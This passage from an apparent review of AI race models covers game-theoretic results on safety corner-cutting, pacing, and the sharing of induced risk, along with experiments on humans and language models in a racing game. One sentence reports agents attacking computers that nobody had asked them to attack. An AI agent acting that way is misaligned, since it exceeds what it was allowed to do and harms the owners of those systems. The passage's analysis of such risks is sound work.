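| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because some teams learn from it that they need to cut corners. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk if it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams, so a leader with a narrow lead takes few precautions.

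More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because the winner of a large race is then rarely one of the weak teams that take risks. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

A lone team has no reason to take any risk in this model, so every stand-alone risk is zero and all of the risk is induced. In the race with a 25% risk, either of the two teams could remove the whole risk by dropping out, so their marginal contributions sum to 50 points, twice the total. In the corresponding race with five teams, the risk is 70%, and one team's departure would lower it only to 62.5%. The five marginal contributions therefore sum to 37.5 points, about half the total. The sum of marginal contributions can overstate or understate the risk of the same kind of race, depending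 on how many teams are in it.

### Laggards that gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that learn over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the technology. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits long enough learns to deploy safely, unless its rival wins first.

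A simplified calculation shows when a laggard would gamble. Suppose the laggard will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and some chance of winning, and otherwise it loses. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −e.

| Laggard | Enmity | Chance of winning | Value of waiting | Value of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and hostile | 0.8 | 20% | −0.80 | −0.66 |
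| Capable, less hostile | 0.2 | 20% | −0.20 | −0.24 |
| Weak and hostile | 0.8 | 1% | −0.80 | −0.81 |

A state gambles on safety only if it is behind, capable and hostile to its rival. Stafford and colleagues compare such a state to a runner who is behind near the end of a race and can win only by cutting a corner. A runner who is far behind gives up, and one who is level can hope to win fairly.

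If a capable, hostile laggard catches up, the shared risk can fall, because the former laggard now understands the technology better and can deploy an equally powerful version more safely. The risk rises if the laggard is weak or less hostile, because catching up gives a state that would have waited a reason to compete. A leader that expects its rival to gamble may also deploy early, to end the race before the rival causes a disaster.

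In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wider lead is always safer. When capabilities are public and enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead accepts an 80% chance of disaster, while one that is 0.8 ahead accepts 20%. The most capable team always wins and only the winner can cause a disaster, so a desperate laggard is harmless. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, the laggard can deploy a dangerous system itself. If the danger depends on how far the leader has outpaced safety research, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, a lead over rivals helps only if the leader uses it to slow down.

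A dangerous laggard seems a realistic possibility among states, at least if systems somewhat behind the best ones could still cause a catastrophe. This matters for policies such as the American restrictions on chip exports to China. A wider gap between leader and laggard would make the world safer if the laggard gave up or the leader spent the extra time on safety, but could make it more dangerous if the laggard became desperate and could still cause a catastrophe. Stafford and colleagues note that other countries could reduce the danger by helping either the laggard or the leader, though they think reducing enmity may work better. A state with no AI programme could therefore raise or lower the total risk.

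### Information and decisive prizes

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a tiny lead guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) adds luck, so a lead improves a team's odds but doesn't guarantee that it wins. The size of the improvement depends on a number m, called decisiveness. At m = 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 65% chance of winning. As m grows, that chance approaches 100%.

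Adding luck to the race changes the result about information. In a numerical example with two teams and high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6. Rivals who learn that they are close cut corners, while rivals who learn that they are far apart relax, and this calming effect is larger when the race is less decisive. Treaty inspections that reveal how advanced each state is could therefore reduce or increase the danger, depending on how close the states are and how much a small lead matters.

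Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. Suppose the winner's safety level counts for three quarters of the world's safety and the loser's for a quarter. Under their formula, the risk in the earlier two-team race rises from 25% to about 44%, because some of each team's safety effort now protects the world only if its rival wins, and a team with maximum enmity doesn't value that protection.

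In the other models, too, a more decisive prize is more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Its inputs are illustrative and include a 75% chance of catastrophe when all three race. If a head start improved a company's odds of winning only half as much, the risk would be 49%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes an extreme case in which a catastrophe would hurt both rivals whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out of their calculations and they deploy early however large the danger is. That result depends on the winner gaining a very large advantage.

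Nobody knows how decisive a lead in AI would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites writers who think the first state to build superintelligence could take over the world, and others who think spies would soon erase its advantage. Governments act on what they believe, so even a mistaken belief that the winner takes everything would be enough to cause the danger.

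### More developers

When there are more developers, each may devote a smaller share of its effort to safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the pool towards speed. To take an invented example, one firm with 100 researchers might assign 50 to safety, whereas five firms with 20 researchers each might assign only 5 each, halving the total to 25.

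When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though each expects to be worse off once AI is as capable as humans. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. The effect of extra resources also depends on this level. Below it, they can make the outcome safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. A treaty that capped computing power could therefore make a race between a few developers less safe.

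One of the three economists had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), each player chooses how tightly to restrain its technology, and the loosest choice sets the risk for everyone. The risk is highest with two players. With more, a player that loosens its restraints is less likely to win the prize, but a catastrophe would be just as bad for it. In a numerical example where the prize is a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe and the contest is very decisive, the risk is 42% with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten.

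This result assumes that an extra player affects the danger only by changing how loosely the others restrain their technology. That would be right if every system had the same hidden flaw, and it appeared once any developer went too far. If each developer can also have accidents of its own, extra developers add risk directly. Gan finds that companies may then slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculates, from one company to five.

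Even when the players in Polborn's model are unequal, they all choose the same level of restraint in equilibrium. Otherwise, a more restrained player could loosen its restraints to match its rivals' and improve its chance of winning without adding to the danger. The player that most wants the prize determines the common level. This is a weakest-link problem, like the dykes of Anarchia, except that the residents now compete for a prize, and a lower dyke improves a resident's chance of winning it. In such a race, persuading the most eager state to want victory less would do more good than persuading all the others.

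### Does safety cost speed?

All these models assume that precautions slow a developer down or weaken its system. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition to release new models has also created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. To the extent that safer systems are also more useful, rivalry would encourage safety. But a tool that makes a model follow ordinary instructions may not prevent it from seizing power, and tests for rare disasters still take time. The models' assumption therefore seems more plausible for catastrophic risks than for everyday faults.

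When research makes AI safer, rivals may respond by taking more risks. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples with fairly low enmity, a state always deploys the most powerful version of its AI if the chance of disaster is below about 17% per attempt. Above about 20%, both states hold that version back. Lowering the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore make the race more dangerous overall. The effect is weaker in Gan's model. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if companies kept the same pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%.

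*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that rivalry can also make firms wait to learn from their rivals' experiments, although a large first-mover advantage can still make them deploy too early.

### Dividing the risk that a race adds

Suppose state A alone would create a 3% risk and state B alone 2%, but if they race each other, the total risk is 11%. The stand-alone risks sum to 5 points, so the race adds another 6. A's marginal contribution is 11 − 2, or 9 points, and B's is 11 − 3, or 8. These sum to 17 rather than 11 because both include the 6 points added by the race. The Shapley value splits those 6 points equally, so A's share is 6 and B's is 5.

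These figures don't show which state behaves more recklessly under pressure. Suppose that the race raises A's own risk from 3% to 4% and B's from 2% to 7%, and that the two accidents cannot both happen. Negotiators could assign the risk the race adds in several ways.

| Who answers for the induced risk | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| The state that takes it | 4 | 7 |
| The state whose pressure caused it | 8 | 3 |
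| Both equally (Shapley value) | 6 | 5 |
| A alone, for starting the race | 9 | 2 |

In a race between two states, the Shapley value is always halfway between the shares in the top two rows. It therefore treats pressuring a rival and giving in to pressure as equally serious. That is reasonable when the states threaten each other, but harder to defend when B's programme is modest and A has announced that it intends to dominate the world, or when A is developing AI carefully and B panics.

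Negotiators who want to assign the risk from the race to the state that started it have to decide what counts as starting it. If A developed AI first and each state's share were the risk it added when it began developing AI, A's share would be 3 points and B's would be 8. B's share would then include all the risk added by the race, even if B had rushed only because A did.

The United States and China could each claim to be responding to the other. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, similarly argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If they are right, there is a case for assigning the United States more than half of the induced risk. But according to Lawfare, Vice President Vance has warned that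 a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." On that view, the pressure to race comes from China. An equal split would let negotiators avoid settling this dispute, though a state that could show it had only reacted could fairly object.

When the induced risk is divided among causes instead of states, the shares also depend on the order in which the causes are removed. According to Gan, companies race because they compete for a prize and because each ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others. Removing the prize first eliminates 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the pace that would be best for the companies together. If the companies already take the danger to one another into account, removing the prize eliminates only 39% of the original gap. Gan averages the two figures, as the Shapley method does, and attributes 65% of the gap to the prize. These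 figures assume a 75% chance of catastrophe in the race. With a 25% chance, the average is 44%.

The state that started a race may not be able to end it. Suppose A returns to the pace it would choose alone, which lowers its own risk by 1 point. If B then slows down too, the total risk falls by 6 points, but if B carries on at full speed, the total falls by only 1. How much A can reduce the total therefore depends on how B would respond, which the shares in the table don't show.

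The models disagree about how rivals respond when one competitor slows down. In a UChicago Harris article, Bueno de Mesquita says firms might support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. The article also reports that a company's credible commitment to caution should make its competitors slow down. Gan is less hopeful. If one of the three companies in Gan's model adopts the best common pace, the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction from a rule that binds all three. In other versions of the model, a small amount of restraint by one company makes its rivals speed up. A state that could end a race by slowing down has a strong reason to do so first, but its restraint would be worth much more under an agreement that also bound its rivals.

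## Models in which shared danger makes states hold back

A catastrophe would harm the state that caused it as well as its rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, fear of that harm was often too weak to stop teams from cutting corners. In other models, the same fear would make rivals slow down under some conditions without being forced to.

The question became practical in July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. By September, more than 1,300 people had signed, according to Fortune (2026).

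That month Anthropic's chief executive joined the call in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, he argued, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside each company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX backed him (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the call came from the company then winning the race.

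### When rivals would pace themselves

Fudenberg and Koh start from these calls and ask when two profit-seeking firms would pace themselves, that is, slow down enough for safety research to keep up. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, so a firm that keeps racing eventually outruns it.

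Risk depends only on how far the leader's capability exceeds the safety threshold. The rate at which disaster strikes may grow as that gap widens, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of capability it gains and falls by β for each unit its rival gains. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit from advancing together.

Suppose g = 0.5, α = 0.30 and β = 0.10, with time in years, and both firms are exactly at the safety threshold. They can pace, which means advancing half a unit a year at no risk, or race and advance a full unit. The extra half unit raises each firm's profit growth by 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.10), or 0.10 a year. Racing together is therefore worse for both if it brings a hazard of more than 0.10, which is roughly a 10% chance of disaster each year. In general, the pacing strategy is an equilibrium if

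effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The effective hazard is the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth the same as under the true hazard. The true hazard may rise as the race goes on.

A second cutoff applies if a firm expects its rival to race whatever happens. If a leader slows down, the rival's progress still reduces the leader's profit, so the leader loses the full α for each unit of capability it gives up. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 here.

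The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to three constant hazards, assuming the firms discount future profits at 25% a year. Values are in years of current profit.

| Hazard per year | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Which strategies are equilibria | Longest pause both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 7.7 | 6.7 | Only racing | None |
| 0.12 | 5.9 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing | 0.6 years |
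| 0.18 | 4.3 | 6.7 | Only pacing | 1.8 years |

In the middle row, both firms would be better off pacing, but each would race if it expected the other to race. The last column applies to firms that are level but already above the safety threshold. They have to pause until safety research catches up, giving up profit growth and remaining in danger while they wait. At a hazard of 0.12, they would rather race than wait more than about seven months. A call to pace the frontier could therefore come too late, even if the firms would have heeded it earlier.

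Greater danger, more patience and faster safety research all make restraint easier in this model. Fiercer rivalry allows pacing at much lower hazards, but it also allows firms to get stuck at those hazards in a race that neither wants. If β rises from 0.10 to 0.25, the lower cutoff falls from 0.10 to 0.025, because firms that hurt each other so much gain little by advancing together. The upper cutoff stays at 0.15.

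Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about lost profits. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. A government that valued its citizens' lives would care about that harm.

### Progress that rivals can't see

Each firm has to be able to tell whether the other is keeping the bargain. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a version in which a new system stays secret for a fixed time before its developer deploys it. A firm can then race unnoticed and build a lead that its rival can never close.

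With the same numbers and a hazard of 0.12, pacing survives if systems stay secret for up to about 3.2 years. At a hazard of 0.105, just above the lower cutoff, the limit is about eight months. At 0.15 or more, pacing can survive any amount of secrecy. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased systems, as Amodei proposes, would shorten the period of secrecy and could make pacing possible where it would otherwise fail.

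The calculation assumes that a secret system endangers nobody until its developer deploys it. That looks too optimistic. Fortune reports that the 2026 incidents occurred while companies were testing their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. States' secret programmes could likewise add risk before any rival knew about them.

### When the danger cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion about fear. Two states can each deploy an AI system that is worth V to the winner if it is safe, which has probability π. Deployment costs I, and an unsafe system costs each state D, whoever deployed it. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

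πV − (1 − π)D − I for the state that deploys first, and −(1 − π)D for the other.

The harm from catastrophe is the same in both positions, so it doesn't affect which is better. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I.

Suppose π is 80%, I is 10 and D is 100. Each state wants to deploy first once V passes 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V is above 37.5. Between these values is the "suicide region", in which states deploy at an expected loss because they expect to lose even more by coming second. If D rises to 1,000, the top of the region rises to 262.5 but the bottom stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss and doesn't make them less likely to deploy.

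Whether shared danger makes a state hold back depends on what happens when it waits. In the preemption model, its rival deploys instead, with the same chance of catastrophe, so waiting protects nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down in time keeps both firms safe at least until the follower catches up. The preemption paper attributes a similar disagreement with a RAND Corporation model to timing, since RAND's states choose whether to cooperate before a race begins, while states in the preemption model are already racing.

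The costs also cancel only if the rivals are equally careful. If D is 1,000 and a state's own system is 80% likely to be safe while its rival's is 90% likely to be safe, the same formulas imply that the state would want to go first only if V exceeded 137.5. Fear of catastrophe would then restrain the less careful state, provided it recognized that it was less careful.

Sharing the prize could also close the suicide region. With D at 100, guaranteeing the second state 40% of a safe system's value would raise the point at which states want to deploy first from 12.5 to 62.5, the best point for the two together.

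### A choice between racing and pausing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses can still win later, with a safe system. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. In a winner-takes-all contest, a safe win is worth 1 and losing to a safe rival is worth 0. If either state loses control of its system, both lose C.

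For two equally capable states, the formulas give the same three regimes as Fudenberg and Koh's model. If C is below about 1.6, each state races even if the other pauses. If C is above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Between those values, each does best by copying the other. These figures assume that a small lead matters a great deal. With twice as much technological uncertainty, the cutoffs fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then improves a state's odds less.

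The results change if one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, so the risk of catastrophe, all of which comes from the laggard, is 38% × 15%, or 5.7%.

Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, experts' warnings and new government safety institutes as signs that people now rate the cost of losing control more highly, but they accept that there is still limited room for a moratorium. A government that equated loss of control with human extinction would presumably put C far above 8.9. It is less clear whether governments believe that racing carries anything like a 15% risk.

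### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Gan compares the strength of shared fear with the forces that work against it. In his model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

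A company accepts another month of delay only if it makes the world sufficiently safer. Gan measures danger as minus the natural logarithm of the chance of survival, so a 75% risk is about 1.39. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces this number by 0.0025. A racing company requires a reduction of about 0.083, which is 33 times as much. This hurdle has three parts:

- 0.0025 because profits arrive later;
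- 0.005 because each company ignores the danger it creates for the other two;
- 0.075 because delay worsens its chance of winning the prize.

The last part is three times as large as it would be if companies counted the danger they pose to one another, so the prize does not account for all of it. A company that counted this danger would have a hurdle of only 0.0275. The Shapley method attributes about 0.05 of the gap between racing and the common rule to the prize and 0.03 to the ignored danger.

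These numbers come from Gan's modelling choices, not from measurements. He set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, and attributed to the prize whatever the other two parts couldn't explain. When he starts from a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, the whole hurdle is only about 0.017, of which the prize accounts for about 0.01.

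Shared danger still slows companies strongly in this model. If speed had no effect on who won the prize, each company's concern for its own future would stretch the period to 55 months and cut the risk to 12%. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common-rule pace if they all published their discoveries at once, because none could get ahead. But he notes that the discoveries would also reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out. A voluntary agreement on safety audits, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, would not slow the companies in his model, because they could still choose their speed.

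### What does the follower owe?

Even if only the leader's position creates risk, a follower may share responsibility for it, because the follower could have created risk by racing alone. Suppose two states behave like Fudenberg and Koh's firms in the earlier example, with a hazard of 0.12. The leader starts at the safety threshold and the follower one unit below it. If the leader races for five years, the risk is 45%, with or without the follower. If the follower raced alone, it would reach the threshold after two years and create a 30% risk over the remaining three.

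| Measure | Leader | Follower | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone risk | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Marginal contribution | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Shapley value | 30 | 15 | 45 |

These shares, in percentage points, are for the case where both states race. But the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower, which has not yet added any risk, to do after catching up. If the leader races, its future is worth 5.9 years of current profit. If it slows to the pace of safety research, its future is worth 6.1 years if the follower also slows to that pace once they are level, but only 5.6 if the follower keeps racing.

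Whether the follower pushed the leader into racing depends on the comparison. Without a follower, the leader would have raced anyway, because no rival's progress would have reduced its gains. A follower bent on racing therefore adds nothing compared with having no follower, but it adds the full 45 points compared with a follower that credibly promises to pace. The second comparison seems fairer for a treaty, since the follower will exist either way and negotiators can only influence what it does. But it is relevant only at hazards between the two cutoffs, 0.10 and 0.15. Below 0.10, no promise from the follower would lead to lasting restraint, and above 0.15 the leader has reason to slow down even if the follower races.

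In this model, the follower's duty would be to stop at the safety threshold and let others check that it has stopped. It wouldn't have to slow down before then. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower races until it catches up, and they note that a slower follower would make the leader less willing to wait.

The leader would have a duty to wait, though it would lose its lead. Amodei, by contrast, wants coordinated pacing that preserves America's lead. China would then have to slow down while still behind, and the leader rule gives no safety reason to require that. An American negotiator could reply that the rule is wrong because systems behind the frontier are already dangerous. Roussel and colleagues' model would support that reply, since its laggard creates the entire 5.7% risk while the leader pauses. If the negotiator were right, the follower would have a duty to hold back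 from the start, and as strong a claim as anyone to see the evidence that its systems were dangerous.

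## Experiments on races, thresholds and weakest links

The models of rivalry make different predictions about whether states would slow down when facing a shared danger. Researchers have tested how people behave in simplified versions of these situations, with small sums of money at stake.

### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them up, and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied split the prize.

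Unsafe moves also earned more points per round, but they exposed the winner to a setback that wiped out everything the winner had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The table shows what the rules imply for a player's expected points in a race of nine rounds, the average length.

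| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

One Unsafe move was enough to beat a careful rival, who then ended up with about 9 points. The move was worth almost as much at a maximum risk of 90% as at 10%, so players always had a strong reason to stay half a step ahead.

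Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses: that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choices in a separate gambling task didn't predict how they played.

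The experimenters added the 10% version later, and players in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. But more than two thirds of those players were South African, compared with less than a quarter in the 60% version. The difference in Unsafe choices is not statistically significant in the main regressions, which control for nationality and cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

In an exploratory analysis, the rival's last move did predict a player's choice. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the coefficient on a rival's Unsafe move was 0.607 (p = 0.002), enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. The coefficient was only 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

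Falling behind was also associated with more Unsafe play, but the evidence is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe (p = 0.048). This link is not significant if the analysis does not account for how each player opened the race (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated pattern is reversed, with those ahead more likely to choose it again.

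Players who were behind also had a reason other than desperation to choose Unsafe. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher payments for Unsafe moves at no risk. A state losing an AI race would not be protected in this way if its own system caused a catastrophe.

The biggest difference from AI catastrophe is that a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. The experiment therefore tests whether people will gamble with their own winnings to beat a rival, not whether they would gamble with everyone's safety or whether fear of a shared disaster would slow them down, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Players might be more careful if a setback could also hurt others, or less careful if others bore most of the harm.

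### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), a team that included both experimenters, then had AI models play the game. Their paper, *Humans Are More Diverse*, compares seven language models with the human players over the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%, compared with a human average of 56%.

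GPT-5.4-nano came closest to that average, at 54%, but its choices depended much less on the rival's last move. That move accounted for 7% of the predictive weight in a statistical model of GPT-5.4-nano's choices, compared with 48% in the equivalent model for people. People also varied more. Pham and colleagues grouped similar races together and found eleven common patterns of play, though about 13% of races fitted none. The humans showed all eleven patterns, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

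Instructions that described the company's executive as a bold risk-taker instead of a very cautious one raised a model's rate of Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points. In people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no correlation with Unsafe play. A researcher who used language models to simulate rival governments could therefore get almost any result by choosing the model and the description.

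It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When tested, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. The other models may have done better, but Pham and colleagues didn't report the same test for them.

Two of the models also played in races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. The payments and prompts also changed with the number of players, so these figures are a poor test of the theory that larger races are more dangerous.

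### Reaching a joint target

Other experiments give a group a target that it must reach to avoid a loss. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a well-known version that Milinski and colleagues devised in 2008. Six people started with €40 each and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they hadn't paid in. If it fell short, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing their remaining money.

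Each person who paid an equal share of the target gave €20 and kept €20. If nobody paid, each could expect to keep €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at a 50% risk and €4 at a 90% risk. Paying was clearly worthwhile for the group only at the 90% risk, and even then only about half of the groups reached the target.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied what happens when nobody knows the exact threshold for danger. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid each member €0.05, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

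In some groups, a spinning wheel later set the loss between €10 and €20, the threshold between 100 and 200 chips, or both. The table gives the average number of chips per group.

| What the students didn't know | Proposed | Pledged | Bought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss |
| The size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | All 10 avoided it |
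| The threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | Loss certain for 9 groups, 93% likely for 1 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | Loss certain for 7 groups, 80–91% likely for 3 |

Students who didn't know the threshold proposed and pledged more chips than students who knew it, but bought only about half as many. To see why, suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine students have bought 15 chips each. The last student can buy 15 for €6, get €0.75 of that back through the payments for each chip, and avoid a loss of €15. Even if the loss might be as low as €10, buying is still worth it.

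If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range cuts the chance of the loss by one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from that, plus the usual €0.05, but pays €1 for the chip. The whole group gains €2, so everyone would like the others to buy the extra chips.

This complicates the earlier point that uncertainty about a threshold can make expected risk additive. Each chip in the range has the same effect whoever buys it, so responsibility is easy to divide. But no single chip is decisive, so a student can leave the buying to others. Uncertainty about the threshold would let negotiators calculate each state's fair share, but it also gives states less reason to contribute that share.

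A follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), varied the uncertainty about the threshold by changing its possible range while keeping its average at 150 chips. The third column shows what one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer when the group's total is within the range.

| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss | Value of another chip | Students who kept their pledge |
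|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | Up to €15.05 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | €1.55 | 80% |
| 140–160 | None | €0.80 | 55% |
| 135–165 | None | €0.55 | 46% |
| 100–200 | None; one group had a 7% chance | €0.20 | 18% |

(The results in the top and bottom rows match those from 2012 and probably come from the same sessions.)

Cooperation collapsed once a chip was worth less to its buyer than it cost, which in theory happens when the range is wider than about 16 chips. Experts on AI are far from knowing the threshold for catastrophe to within 10% or so, if there is one. But the cutoff depends on the size of the loss. If each student stood to lose €100 instead of €15, a group could in theory sustain full cooperation even with a range of 100 to 200. A government that expected to lose vastly more from an AI catastrophe than from preventing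 it might therefore cooperate despite the uncertainty, provided it trusted the others to do the same.

Even an uncertain threshold may help cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they face one than when harm grows step by step. In most of these games the players know the odds, whereas nobody knows the odds for AI. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites some experiments in which groups did worse without known odds and others that found no significant difference.

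### When the lowest effort counts

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested the weakest-link rule in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991) describes the design in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another, then learned the lowest effort in the group and played again. A student earned $0.60, plus $0.20 for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus $0.10 for each unit of their own.

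If every student chose 7, each earned $1.30 a round, and if every student chose 1, each earned $0.70. Nobody could gain by choosing a lower number when the others all chose 7. But a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Within ten rounds, 72% of the students were choosing 1.

The experimenters then made effort free, and 96% of the students chose 7 by the fifth round. When effort cost money again, the same students' choices fell faster than before, even though they had just seen that the whole group could choose 7. Within five rounds, 84% chose the lowest level.

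Pairs of students did much better. When the same two people played together throughout, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Part of the reason is that a larger group is more likely to include someone who chooses low effort. The unilateralist's curse involves similar arithmetic. Suppose a student thinks each other player has a 95% chance of choosing 7 and otherwise chooses 1. With one partner, choosing 7 earns the student $1.24 on average. With 14 others, the chance that all of them choose 7 is only 49%, so choosing 7 earns about $0.69 on average, slightly less than the $0.70 from choosing 1.

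Pairs who changed partners every round showed no clear trend, so group size alone doesn't explain the result. A player with a lasting partner has a reason to choose high effort now, in the hope that the partner will follow. This is encouraging for AI, since only a few states can build the most advanced systems and they can't change rivals. It would be less encouraging if many more states could build them.

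Talking probably helps too. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game with a known threshold, most students planned to buy 15 chips, just enough for the group to reach 150, so one person buying fewer could make the group fail. Most of these groups succeeded after a single exchange of pledges, although they were nearly as large as the groups that fell to the lowest effort. In each of the two groups that failed, one student bought far fewer chips than promised.

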